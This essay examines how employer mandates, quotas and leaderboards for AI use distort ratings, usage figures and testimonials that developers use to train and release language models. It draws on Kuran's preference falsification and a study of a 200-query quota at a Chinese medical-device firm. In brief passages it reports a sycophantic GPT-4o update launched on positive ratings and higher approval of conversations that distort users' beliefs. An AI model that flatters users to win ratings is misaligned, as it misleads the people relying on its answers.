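# How workplace pressure to use AI distorts the feedback used to judge and train models

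## Feedback from deployed models and how it is used

A company that releases a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text) keeps learning about it from its users. Users rate the model's answers, and the company logs their activity. Some users also describe, in surveys or marketing material, what the model has done for their work. Developers use this feedback to train the next version and decide whether to release it. Their sales teams quote it to customers, and people cite it in debates about how AI affects productivity.

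Many of these users now use AI at work because they have been told to. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms increasingly track their employees' AI use and include it in performance evaluations, and that some set a minimum. The minimum can be an amount of time on an AI platform or a number of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes and that vendors usually meter, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Here, "mandate" means any such demand, from a stated expectation to an enforced quota. A rating that someone gives under a mandate may reflect obedience as well as the quality of the answer, and the developer can't separate the two because it sees only the rating.

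### One thumbs-up and its readers

In a hypothetical case, a claims analyst at an insurance firm must use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office programs, and her manager checks that she does. She asks it to summarise a long email thread. The summary reads well but leaves out a deadline, which she notices because she wrote the email that set it. She copies the summary into the case file, adds the deadline by hand and clicks thumbs-up. Some months later, her firm agrees to a customer story, which is marketing about a satisfied client, and in it she says Copilot saves her an hour a day.

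The analyst is hypothetical, but Microsoft says it does collect this kind of feedback. It collects her click immediately. If she then presses "Submit" in the pane that opens, it also receives her prompt and Copilot's response, and she can agree to send more, such as the chat history or the files Copilot used. Microsoft tells the administrators who run its software for employers that its engineers receive this material and that it influences which faults they fix first. Those administrators can read the feedback too. Compliance and global administrators at her firm can look up who sent it, while administrators in other roles see it without the sender's name.

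The analyst's thumbs-up or thumbs-down also counts towards a "satisfaction rate" that Microsoft (2026) began showing employers in its Copilot Dashboard in March. The rate combines ratings from the past 28 days, and employers can filter it by organisation and job function. Microsoft's *Measure Copilot sentiment in the Copilot Dashboard with Viva Pulse* (2026) describes a change that adds staff survey answers about Copilot to the same dashboard. The combined rate does not identify the analyst, but it can give her department a score.

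Microsoft defines an active user as anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in Copilot in 28 days, so an employee who requests one summary counts as active for the whole period. Another figure, actions per user, includes the prompt but not what the employee does with the response, so it is the same whether she uses the answer or rejects it. Microsoft nonetheless presents this figure as a guide to how much staff have come to rely on the tool.

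Investors hear figures like these too. On an earnings call in October 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said that Copilot's daily users had grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and that user satisfaction had risen by nearly 20 percent, to a record (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). As Millward reports them, neither figure separates people who chose Copilot from people whose employer required it.

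### Four kinds of evidence

The analyst's click is explicit feedback, a judgement given on purpose, as are scores and choices between two answers. Copying the summary is implicit feedback, a judgement that someone else infers from her behaviour. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clicks, copies and skips. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback within conversations, where a user may praise an answer, rephrase the request or point out a mistake.

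Usage figures are counts of activity, such as active users, queries or tokens, that people read as signs of a model's value. The line about saving an hour a day is a testimonial, a user's own account of a benefit, and a survey answer about time saved is much the same kind of evidence.

| Evidence | In the analyst's case | Who reads it | Decisions it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | The thumbs-up | The vendor's engineers, the employer's administrators | Training, release |
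| Implicit feedback | Copying the summary, if the vendor logs it | The developer | Training |
| Usage figures | One active user, one action | Managers, the vendor, investors | Release, sales |
| Testimonials | "An hour a day" | Buyers, researchers, officials | Sales, policy |

Implicit feedback takes the most interpretation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It treats a user's reply within ten minutes as a sign of satisfying content. Liu and colleagues labelled the user turns in 109 conversations from two public collections of chat logs and found that later turns often contained complaints and that praise was rare. Both interpretations may be right for their own products. A quick reply to a fictional companion probably means that the user is enjoying it, but a quick reply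 in an office may be the user's third attempt to get a table right.

Companies also rely partly on these signals when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests in which the company gives a new model to a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI launched its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 based on positive signals of this kind. Meta ran each test for a week, typically sending a tenth of the traffic to each model, and judged the models by how many people engaged with the characters and how much.

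Testimonials influence policy less directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. It asked about value because speed can be misleading when someone uses AI to quickly finish a job they would otherwise not have bothered to start. METR studies developers' productivity because it bears on how much AI is accelerating AI research, which matters to governments as much as to software firms.

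### How ratings train a model

Ratings can also change the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce the kind of output people have judged to be better. First, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, or they rate a single answer up or down.

The developer then fits a reward model to those judgements. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and the developer adjusts it until its scores match people's choices as closely as possible. People could not rate every answer that a model writes during training, but a reward model can score them all, including answers unlike any that a person has judged.

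In the last step, the developer trains the original model using the reward model's scores. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends more towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

No one in this process checks why a person clicked. If the analyst's thumbs-up enters the training data, it marks her summary as good even though the deadline is missing.

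Developers differ in how much they rely on feedback from users. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one reward signal among several. The maker of Cursor, a code editor, trains the editor's models on live use. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found signals from live users noisy even after heavy filtering, so they took their main reward from trained annotators' preferences. They fitted models to predict several user reactions but used only two, giving a thumbs-up and continuing the chat, to help select training examples. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*, developers also train on text that AI systems generate from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central part.

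### Pressure, misjudgement and selection

Pressured feedback is a rating, a logged use or a statement that someone gave, or changed, because an employer requires, rewards or watches it. Feedback is not pressured if the person would have given it unchanged without the employer's influence. For example, a colleague of the analyst who works under the same mandate and likes Copilot may give thumbs-ups that he would have given anyway. But if he clicks only because the manager has asked for more ratings, the thumbs-up counts as pressured even though it is sincere, because the developer would otherwise not have received it.

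Gong and colleagues studied a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees similarly lie about how much AI has helped them.

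People can sincerely overrate AI tools without any pressure, and their feedback can be just as flattering. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but thought the tools were speeding them up. METR (2026) puts the slowdown between 2 and 39 percent. METR paid the developers to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI, so an employer's quota is unlikely to explain their mistake. The tools have since improved, and METR now thinks AI probably does speed such developers up, though they may still misjudge by how much.

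Something similar may happen with ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied feedback from consumer users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline. Some of these users may have been misled without noticing. Others, the researchers acknowledge, may have wanted to hand the decision over, in which case the thumbs-up accurately reflected what they wanted.

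Selection concerns who gives feedback and what they give it on. In a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025, developers again had to submit each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's post about the earlier trial, describes the same reluctance over tasks that felt important or daunting. Even if every working time in the data were accurate, the average could still be off, because the tasks on which developers expected the most from AI were missing. METR believes this makes its estimate of the speed-up too low. Ratings have the same weakness because, as Wang and colleagues point out, some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

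Selection made AI look worse than it was in METR's experiment. A mandate to use AI would usually make it look better. If a dataset contains both biases, they could partly cancel, and the developer could conclude that nothing was wrong.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If ratings were anonymous and hidden from her manager, the analyst could freely click thumbs-down. That wouldn't help with a colleague who never noticed that the summary left out the deadline, so someone has to check the summary against the emails. If the dissatisfied staff stopped rating months ago, neither anonymity nor checking will bring them back into the data. The developer has to ask them for feedback or give extra weight to the few similar staff who did answer.

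### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. In the familiar examples, the same organisation sets the target and misreads the numbers. With workplace AI, the employer sets a quota for AI use, but the logs are read by the developer, who may not know the quota exists.

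The feedback can therefore mislead the developer without anyone intending to deceive it. The analyst clicked with her manager in mind and probably didn't think about Microsoft's engineers. An employee who repeats a query to reach a quota of 200 did send it each time, and the log counts it correctly. The manager truthfully tells the board that adoption is up, and the vendor correctly adds up the logs of a thousand firms. The mistake is to treat that total as the number of times people found the model worth using. More data will not correct this, because a quota pushes everyone's usage in the same direction, while careless clicks tend to average out over many users.

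Mandates can distort usage data even if nobody intends them to. Nadella said on the October call that he does not want customers "token-maxxing", or running up token use for its own sake. The employer may also have had a sensible reason for its quota. Gong and colleagues note that a mandate can get workers past the initial effort of learning a new tool, and first-time use at the medical-device company rose significantly after the rule took effect. The quota got people to try the assistant, but it also made the query count a worse measure of whether they had any use for it.

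## What workers say about AI when an employer is watching

A quota changes how much people use an AI tool. An employer can also change what people say about the tool without changing what they think of it. The claims analyst, for example, gave a thumbs-up to a summary that she knew had left out a deadline.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. He developed the idea to explain politics, but it applies to workplaces well enough to suggest which opinions will be missing from an AI developer's data.

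### From a private view to a public answer

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including people working to bring them about, because many people who disliked their government had hidden their dislike. He distinguished a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she conveys to others. His later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

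In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview conducted and published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran describes the cause as "perceived social pressures." Because the pressure only has to be perceived, the analyst has a reason to be careful with her Copilot feedback if she thinks her manager can see it, even if the manager can't.

Her answer takes shape in three steps. She reads the summary and forms a private view of it. She then weighs what each possible answer would do for her, and finally she gives the answer that comes out best. Kuran writes the weighing as a sum:

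V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is her private view and y is the view she states. R is the effect of y on her reputation, and N is the satisfaction she gets from being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. She will praise a summary she thinks is poor if the gain to her reputation is greater than the satisfaction she loses by being dishonest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her manager's approval makes praise worth 3 points more to her than criticism, and that saying something she doesn't believe subtracts 2. She clicks thumbs-up. If the missing deadline would have lost a customer his claim, the dishonesty might subtract 5, and she would complain. So pressure should remove mild complaints before serious ones. A developer would still hear about serious failures, but much less about the many answers that were slightly worse than no help at all. This is an inference from a model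 of political loyalty, and it would be worth testing on real ratings.

Kuran deliberately leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of the sum. One person's stated opinion has so little influence on who rules that she can ignore that benefit when she decides what to say. Likewise, one thumbs-down from the analyst among millions will not noticeably improve Copilot, so even a strong wish for a better tool gives her little reason to rate the current one honestly.

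Kuran contrasts his model with an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people get nothing from honesty and back whichever side rewards them more. If workplace ratings worked that way, they would contain no information about the quality of the answers. In Kuran's model, people also value their integrity, and those who feel most strongly hold out longest. He points to supporters of the Shah of Iran who stayed loyal, at great risk, even after the Shah's fall. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-down from someone whose employer wants enthusiasm is stronger evidence than a thumbs-up from the same person, because she had to give something up to send it.

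The model fits the office less well when workers stay silent. Kuran assumes that everyone ends up publicly siding with the government or the opposition, but an office worker can usually skip the rating, which is enough to distort a satisfaction rate. If ten satisfied and ten dissatisfied people all rate a tool, it scores 50 percent. If half the dissatisfied people don't rate it, it scores 67 percent, even though every rating is honest.

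### Why praise discourages the next critic

In Kuran's model, the reward for supporting a side grows with the number of people who already support it publicly. Each new supporter therefore makes joining a little more attractive relative to dissenting. He told Mounk that there is "safety in numbers", and that the first critic cannot know whether a second will follow.

The analyst's claim in the customer story that Copilot saves her an hour a day can discourage her colleagues from reporting problems with it. Once the story has appeared, a colleague who complains that Copilot leaves out deadlines is also contradicting a co-worker whom the firm chose to feature, and his manager may wonder whether the fault is his rather than the software's.

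Suppose five analysts all privately dislike the tool. Two of them would criticise it in a meeting if one other person already had, and the other three would wait for two, three and four critics respectively. Nobody speaks first, so the manager hears no criticism. If one of the first two were slightly bolder and spoke unprompted, the other four would follow in turn and the manager would hear five complaints, even though the team's opinion of the tool would be the same.

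In one of Kuran's larger examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, privately wants everything the opposition wants, yet everyone publicly supports the government. If people came to expect that slightly more than 15 percent would speak out, that expectation would lead more people to speak out, and so on until everyone did. Kuran also shows that growing private discontent can't start a revolution on its own. For ratings, this means that a model could get worse for its users while their stated satisfaction stayed the same, and that a sudden drop in stated satisfaction need not be caused by any recent change in the model.

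People who hide their views also lose information. Kuran's 1991 paper *Now out of Never* applies the theory to Eastern Europe and argues that people there had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Each sceptic in an office may similarly believe that her colleagues' enthusiasm is sincere and conclude that she is the only one who has a problem with the tool.

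In this model, the crowd mostly sets the reward, but an employer can set it directly. A dissenter in a small team will probably care about her promotion even if she cares little about what her four colleagues think.

### Careers that depend on using AI

Several large employers have explicitly linked promotion to AI use. Accenture, a consulting firm, told its associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. In February 2026 it began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. The Irish Times reported this in *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), citing people familiar with the policy and an internal email seen by the Financial Times.

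An Accenture spokesperson told Fortune that serving clients well requires adopting the latest tools (Burleigh, 2026, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*). The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. Burleigh also reports that Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in September 2025 that the firm would be "exiting" people it could not retrain in the skills it needed. Sweet was talking about skills, but an employee who has learned to use a tool and thinks it is bad may still hesitate to say so, in case her manager mistakes her opinion for a lack of skill.

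Some Accenture employees call the AI tools "broken slop generators", according to The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage*. A few remarks can't show how many colleagues agree, but they do reveal criticism that can't be seen in log-in counts, where these employees count as adopters as long as they keep signing in.

KPMG, another professional services firm, already tracked its employees' use of tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Burleigh reports that the firm is adding AI to its annual performance reviews from the 2026 cycle and will grade staff on how well they have met its AI goals. An employee there who rates a Copilot answer is therefore rating a product that also figures in her own review.

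Since 2025, Ring, Amazon's home security business, has required everyone applying for promotion to explain how they use AI, and has required managers to show how it helps them do more without adding staff. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, said the aim was to reward innovative thinking. Applicants can comply without lying, but those who tried the tools and found them useless have nothing good to write in that section. The applications will therefore contain many accounts of AI helping and few of it failing, which would make them biased evidence of AI's benefits.

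Meta introduced a policy of this sort and later retreated from it. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that the company would reward "exceptional AI-driven impact" and that using AI to deliver results was becoming a core expectation (HR Grapevine, 2025, citing a memo obtained by Business Insider). *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the policy was fully in force by February 2026. In September Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards, according to WIRED, which spoke to three employees who had received the announcement. Under the new guidance, which drops the phrase "usage of AI", results count whether people achieve them by AI "or other means".

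Meta disputes that much has changed. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company has always evaluated people on their contributions and never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations. But about two dozen former employees allege in a lawsuit over layoffs in May that such labels tracked AI use, and that people on health or family leave suffered because they could not build up AI use while away. Meta denies the allegations. 龙 writes in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, based on reporting by The Information, that token use had been among hundreds of indicators in Meta's performance management system. 龙 also reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff in April not to use AI tools merely for the sake of using them.

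The honesty of feedback may depend less on which side is right about the labels than on what employees believed. Some told WIRED that the new wording freed them from pressure to use AI where it made no sense. Others still think that management wants them to prove they can use it well. Even after a company deletes a criterion from a form, its staff may keep answering as if it were there.

Meta's employees can also give feedback directly to the company developing the AI they use. They have been testing Hatch, an AI agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf, before its expected public release. Meta encourages the testing without requiring it, and WIRED suggests that employees no longer need to fear that declining will hurt their performance reviews. While they had that fear, employees trying out Meta's AI tools had a personal reason to seem enthusiastic to the company that was evaluating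 both them and the tools.

### Managers and the benefits that workers report

None of these cases measures how much an employer changes what people say. The largest relevant dataset comes from Gallup. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's panel of US workers to study how managers affect AI adoption. The sample covers 33,743 people between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, most of whom answered more than once. Over that time, the share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7 to 27.4 percent.

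Gallup asked these workers whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for bringing AI into its work. Those who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after Makridis accounted for their demographics, the survey date and their views of their workplace. No other workplace factor was nearly as strongly associated with frequent use. Workers who reported useful feedback and trust in their leaders were also more likely to say there was a clear strategy. Makridis thinks people may infer the strategy from how their managers behave day to day rather than from a formal announcement.

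Makridis then looked at how engaged workers felt with their jobs. Among people who saw no clear strategy, frequent AI users were about as engaged as people who rarely or never used it. Among those who did see one, frequent users were more engaged by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Much of this came from differences between people. When Makridis compared workers with themselves at other times, the extra engagement associated with a clear strategy fell from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations.

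The estimates most relevant to feedback come from Makridis, who compared the productivity gains workers said they got from AI with their trust in their leaders. Across the whole sample, trust made almost no difference to the gains that frequent users reported. But when the same frequent user's trust rose by one standard deviation, their perceived gain rose by an average of 0.61 standard deviations, or 0.72 after allowing for trends in each occupation. These estimates are imprecise. The smaller one has a standard error of 0.27, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1.

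That result has at least three possible explanations. Good managers may give people training, time and suitable tasks, so that AI really does help them more. A worker who likes her leaders may also think better of whatever they introduce, in which case her answer is sincere but a developer would learn little from it about the software. Or she may be saying what she thinks her manager wants to hear.

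Fear of the manager is probably the weakest of these explanations for Gallup's results. Gallup asks the questions, not the employer, and according to its notes on method, people fill in the web surveys themselves. Their answers are therefore closer to Kuran's secret ballot than ratings given inside the employer's own software would be. If fear were inflating the answers, workers who distrust their leaders should also exaggerate the most, but Makridis found larger reported gains among those who trust them. A frightened worker might overstate her trust as well, but she would have little reason to do so for Gallup.

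Real help is harder to distinguish from general goodwill. Workers who trusted their leaders were more likely to use AI to learn new things (37 percent versus 28 percent), but no more likely to use it to automate basic tasks. Goodwill alone would be more likely to raise every answer a little, so this pattern suggests that at least some of the difference is in what people do with AI. It doesn't show that they get more done, because Makridis had no measure of output. The panel also doesn't identify employers, so he could not compare a worker's answer with her colleagues' answers or her firm's actual policy. He says the design does not establish cause and effect.

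The employer's absence from the study also limits what the results can show about mandates. Workers could answer yes to Gallup's question about a clear strategy whether that strategy included a quota or was a helpful page of guidance on what staff may paste into a chatbot.

Gallup's own publications report the same association in simpler terms. In an early 2026 survey of more than 20,000 people, workers who said their managers championed AI were much more likely to say that it had "transformed" their work, according to CFO Dive. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that reported productivity gains are also stronger where managers actively support AI use. These findings come from the same company's employee surveys, so they add little independent support. Gallup also employs Makridis, owns the engagement questions he used and publishes advice for business leaders, which gives it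 some interest in concluding that managers matter. Still, the panel was randomly sampled, which is a good reason to take the association seriously. Staff at two of a developer's customers could therefore report quite different benefits from the same model, even when nobody is watching them answer.

### Reasons to hide AI use or play it down

Kuran's model also applies when the pressure is against AI. People shade their answers towards whatever view their audience rewards, and some audiences see using AI as cheating or laziness. In a team that prides itself on careful writing, the analyst might use Copilot every day and tell her colleagues that she wrote the summaries herself. If she moved to a personal account to hide this, her employer's dashboard would show one fewer active user, even though she was satisfied with the tool and still using it.

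A worker might praise Copilot in a customer story because her manager will read it, then be dismissive about it at lunch. Neither remark reliably shows what she thinks. A researcher who believes the lunchtime remark because it was unofficial is assuming that she wants to please her manager more than the people she eats with.

Workers who fear for their jobs have a more calculated reason to play AI down. Some Meta employees told WIRED they were afraid that if Hatch raised productivity as intended, the company would cut more jobs. An enthusiastic review from them would support the case for replacing them. Makridis found that people who thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Worried workers are therefore well represented among the people whose ratings a developer collects. Some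 may praise the tool to seem adaptable and others may criticize it to seem necessary, and the developer can't tell which they are doing from how much they use it.

A worker might deliberately make AI look worse by marking good answers as bad or handing in the tool's poorest work. An employer with a target to meet could easily describe this as resistance, along with refusing to use the tool or complaining about real faults. Only the deliberate sabotage is false feedback. Refusal produces no rating, and honest complaints are the feedback the developer needs.

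Distrust can lower ratings even when testers are honest. Meta had run a project that recorded employees' keystrokes and other activity as training data, and two employees told WIRED that it had damaged many colleagues' trust in the company's AI tools. Some staff were reluctant to connect Hatch to their personal email and calendars. An assistant that can't see a tester's calendar will be worse at arranging her meetings, so a low rating would accurately describe her experience.

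### How much an admission of pretending is worth

The obvious, though imperfect, way to find out how often people falsify their opinions is to ask them. Econlib describes a study in which researchers at Northwestern University held confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan. Of those students, 88 percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they really did in order to succeed socially or academically.

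The question's wording accounts for much of that striking number. A student who nodded along once at a party in her first year counts the same as one who disguises her politics every day. The question combines social life with coursework. It also asks about pretence in one direction only, so a student who had exaggerated her conservatism to please her family had no way to say so. Students also gave their answers to an interviewer, who may have seemed to be hoping for a yes.

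Surveys about pretending to use AI have the same problems. Asking "Have you ever pretended to use AI at work?" will produce a larger figure than asking about the past week, and neither figure measures how many ratings or queries were false. A worker may take "pretending" to mean claiming to have used a tool she never opened, which leaves no trace in the developer's logs, or opening it and ignoring the answer, which adds a use that looks real. A survey also needs a separate question about concealing AI use to find out how many people do that.

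A survey's sponsor can also influence the result. A company that sells AI training can use a high rate of pretending to argue that staff need courses, and a company that sells monitoring software can use it to argue that employers need better logs. Either can get a helpful result without inventing data, through its choice of wording and respondents. Such a survey can establish that some workers pretend, but its percentage deserves little weight without a published questionnaire and a properly drawn sample. Even with both, the figure would be a share of people, not of pieces of feedback.

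Hale's report documents that employees under pressure to use AI lie about how much it has helped them, but developers can't use the report to calculate a correction to their satisfaction rates.

### Which way the answers lean

Where an employer rewards AI use and can see or request the feedback, that feedback is probably too positive on balance. The policies at Accenture, KPMG and Ring all reward people for appearing to get on well with AI, and none rewards a well-argued complaint. Workers also have reasons to play AI down, but doing so in front of a manager is risky. An employee who fears for her job may want her employer to think less of the tool, but criticizing it could make her look like someone who failed to adapt.

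The direction of the bias is much less certain when the employer isn't watching. In an anonymous survey or a conversation with a reporter, workers are no longer rewarded for praising AI, but they still have their resentment, their worries about layoffs and their pride in doing the work themselves. These could lead them to describe AI as worse than they privately think it is. The opposite biases won't reliably cancel out, because they appear in different places. A developer may see inflated ratings from its business customers, while a journalist who interviews those customers' staff hears overly negative accounts.

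The best test would compare the satisfaction of workers who must use an AI assistant with that of similar workers who can choose, but no published study appears to have done this. Makridis cites his 2021 research with Han on technological change at work more generally, which found that such change improved employees' satisfaction and sense of control most where people trusted management and where managers were more directive. Firm direction from managers therefore need not make people dislike a new technology, and some of the praise from workplaces that require AI use will be genuine.

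Comparing ratings from before and after a mandate could mislead, because the mandate changes who gives the ratings as well as what they say. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 30 choose to use an assistant and 27 of them like it, a satisfaction rate of 90 percent. The firm then makes the assistant compulsory. Of the full 100, 60 privately like it and 40 don't, but half of those 40 give it a thumbs-up anyway, so the recorded rate is 80 percent. The developer sees satisfaction drop by ten points and might reasonably conclude that nobody was pressured into praise, even though the new rate is 20 points higher than the share of workers who like the assistant.

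## How quotas and leaderboards inflate usage figures

A worker who needs a higher query count can produce one with less effort than a false testimonial would take. She has to send queries to raise the count, whereas she could praise an assistant she never opens, but a query takes a few seconds to send and hardly anyone reads it.

Outsiders usually see only usage totals. Gong and colleagues had the full text and time of every query staff sent to the assistant at the medical-device company with the 200-query quota, so they could check what people had asked to meet the quota.

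### A quota of 200 queries

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp, has branches across China. It opened the assistant to its non-production staff on March 1, 2025, having built it on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained it further on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. Even so, only 14.8 percent of employees sent it any queries in the first month.

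On March 31 the chief executive's office made 200 queries a month compulsory. According to an earlier case note on the company by Gong, Li and Pu, an employee who sent fewer than 180 received a formal warning the first time, and repeated shortfalls brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The assistant's interface showed each employee a running count for the month.

By the end of April, 46 percent of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1 percent had. The quota began everywhere on the same day, so there was no comparison group to show how many employees would have tried it anyway. The jump is steep enough that the quota probably explains most of it. About four in ten employees had still never sent a query after three months, even though the quota was compulsory, which suggests that some branches enforced it loosely.

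Those who did use the assistant mostly stopped once they had met the quota. In a typical month under the rule, 12 percent of active users sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Users who found the assistant useful would have had no obvious reason to stop near the quota. The timing of the queries also suggests that people were using the assistant to meet the quota. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, but each of the last few workdays accounted for 7 to 8 percent.

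Gong and colleagues then examined the content of the queries. They counted a query as a repeat only if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already sent that month. To find queries unrelated to work, they gave every query to a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, along with the sender's position, branch and department and the company's line of business. The model sorted the queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. The off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

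Three people also sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's labels closely matched the majority label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The model's input did not include the date of a query or the quota in force, so neither could have made its labeling stricter for one period than another.

The 31 percent of queries that were repeats or off-task is only a rough measure of quota-filling. Some people repeat a question because the first answer was poor, although the researchers point out that repeats clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, even though the assistant hadn't changed. The employee who asked about an air fryer may also have wanted the answer, and a developer would consider that ordinary use even if her employer considered it a waste. The measure also misses some quota-filling, because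 a reworded repeat doesn't count as a repeat, and a sensible question about medical-device rules counts as work even if the sender already knew the answer.

### What disappeared when the quota fell

Staff complained that producing 200 queries took too long, and in July 2025 headquarters halved the quota without looking at the logs. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding, and others waited for written confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to 100 queries in July, eight more did so by December, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota for the rest of the year.

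This confusion gave the researchers something to compare. In any given month, similar employees of the same company were working under different quotas. Gong and colleagues estimated the effect of the lower one with this equation:

Y_ijt = α_i + λ_t + β × LowerTarget_jt + ε_ijt

Y is the outcome for employee i in branch j in month t, such as the number of queries she sends. The term α_i is her usual level, included because some people always use the assistant more than others. The term λ_t covers whatever affects the whole company that month, such as a holiday. LowerTarget is 1 if her branch has switched to the 100-query target and 0 if it hasn't, and ε is everything left over. The main quantity of interest is β, the average change in Y that comes with the switch.

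In an invented example, employees in a branch that switches from the old quota go from 110 queries a month to 70, while those in branches that keep it go from 100 to 90. Queries fell by 40 in the first group and by 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of the switch is a drop of 30 queries a month. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

The actual estimate was close to that. The lower quota reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of the 28.7. All other queries fell by 2.7, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The number of queries with the highest possible score for relevance to the sender's job rose by 11.5.

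The branches were not assigned at random, so reading these estimates as causal assumes that usage in the branches that switched would otherwise have changed in the same way as in the rest. Before the change, employees in the branches that later switched sent an average of 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in those that never did. With so few branches, that gap could be chance, and the method compares changes in usage rather than levels. Usage in the two groups also showed no sign of diverging before the switch, and when the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the estimated effects centred on zero.

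The company's low-quality share fell from 31 percent under the old quota to 18 percent under the new one, but this comparison is descriptive, as are the rise in first-time use and the bunching at 200. The study therefore has good evidence on the effects of relaxing a quota but weaker evidence on the effects of introducing one.

The breakdown by type of user suggests that the classification missed some of the padding. Employees who had been close to 200 queries in at least one month cut their use by about 59 queries, and about 20 of those were neither repeats nor off-task. A lower minimum would not have given them a reason to drop those 20 if they had needed the answers. Among everyone else, total use hardly changed, because about 14 extra work queries replaced about 13 poor ones. Employees who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory also cut their use, by about 53 queries, so people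 who take an early interest in a tool may still pad their usage later.

Bunching continued after the change, with 11 percent of active users sending exactly 100 queries. But 25 percent sent more than 110, whereas only 5 percent had sent more than 220 under the old quota. For that 25 percent, the count again partly reflected how much they wanted to use the assistant.

Sales also rose by an estimated 7 percent after branches switched, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 percent. The estimate is based on just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff had more time to sell, used the assistant for better purposes or avoided a rush at the end of the month, but they could not separate these explanations.

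The size of the increase is hard to explain. In the researchers' own data, each additional repeated or off-task query is associated with about 0.025 percent lower sales. The salespeople sent 28 fewer such queries, so sales should have risen by about 0.7 percent, a tenth of the estimate. That correlation may understate the harm, but the result is more convincing as evidence that sending fewer of these queries did not hurt sales than as a measure of how much the queries had been hurting them.

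### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

People can stop once they reach a quota, but a leaderboard has no stopping point. Several technology companies had leaderboards in early 2026, and most counted tokens, which encouraged the "tokenmaxxing" that Microsoft's chief executive later discouraged. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that executives that spring were promoting high token use as the mark of a strong employee. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

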